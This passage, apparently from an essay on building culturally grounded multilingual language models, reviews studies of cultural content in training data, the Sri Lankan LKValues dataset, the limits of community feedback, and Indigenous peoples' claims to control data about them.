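| Aya, written by a multilingual community | Example answers | 68.0% |

Cultural content does fall after pretraining, but probably less clearly than the table suggests. The CulturaX sample had 10,000 documents from each language except English, so small languages had much more weight than they do in the full corpus. Human checkers also often disagreed about what was cultural. The Aya figure shows that post-training data can include cultural content, depending on whom developers ask to write it.

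Sahu and colleagues then tried to repair a small multilingual model by training it further on only the culturally labeled part of a dataset. Its score rose by 0.2 points on a test of social norms, but fell by 0.8 on everyday cultural knowledge and by 5 on maths. In a second experiment, they kept all the data and added labels for subject, place and type of cultural content. The norms score was 8 points higher than without the labels, but cultural knowledge was still a point lower. Both experiments used English requests translated into 66 other languages, so the data contained little local knowledge. The results are good evidence against repairing a model with translations, but they don't show that feedback from a community's own members would fail.

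In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 Sri Lankans online and kept the 40 values that a majority endorsed. They then used an OpenAI model to turn news stories into about 150,000 English examples of these values, and Google Translate to put the examples into Sinhala. Training on these examples, mixed with general Sinhala instructions, improved two Qwen models' scores on a test of Sri Lankan values in both languages. The benefit did not carry over as well to Cohere's Aya Expanse model.

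A small survey can therefore have a large effect, but an AI system, not the 205 people surveyed, wrote most of the training text. Every example also supports its assigned value, so the training data doesn't show Sri Lankans who reject one. The survey was available in Sinhala, Tamil and English, so Tamil speakers could help choose the country's values in their own language, but the training data contains no Tamil.

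Feedback has a more basic limit when people only rate answers, because they can choose only from what the model can write. If none of four answers tells a Hawaiian story the way a family tells it, picking the best one will not add that version. Raters can write the story themselves, but that would give developers the kind of text their community may have decided to withhold. For many languages, the same few fluent speakers would have to do this work on top of everything else developers ask of them.

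Some knowledge may never fit either format. ** (2025) criticises projects that collect culture by nationality, race or religion and then score models as right or wrong. People also learn a culture by living in it, and much of that knowledge is hard to put into words. A rater may know at once that a model's advice to a mourner is wrong without being able to write down the rule it broke.

Feedback can still do things that more text can't. A community can use it to teach a model to decline requests for sacred stories, admit when it doesn't know a local custom, or send a learner to an elder, all without releasing the stories. A few hundred well-chosen example answers would probably work better for this than a large corpus, because they change a model's behaviour so quickly. These instructions would also be easier to get right than a full account of the community's beliefs.

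But feedback is also data from and about a people, so under the UN definition Indigenous peoples have the same claim to control it. A ranked list of someone's values, linked to their age, region and ethnicity, can reveal more than a song the village performs in public. Some of the Hawaiian teachers were already reluctant to put their own language materials online because they feared others would misuse them. If the community kept its feedback in a database on its own servers, the teachers could warn pupils about a bad answer without giving a company anything, but the company's model would keep making the same mistake for everyone else.
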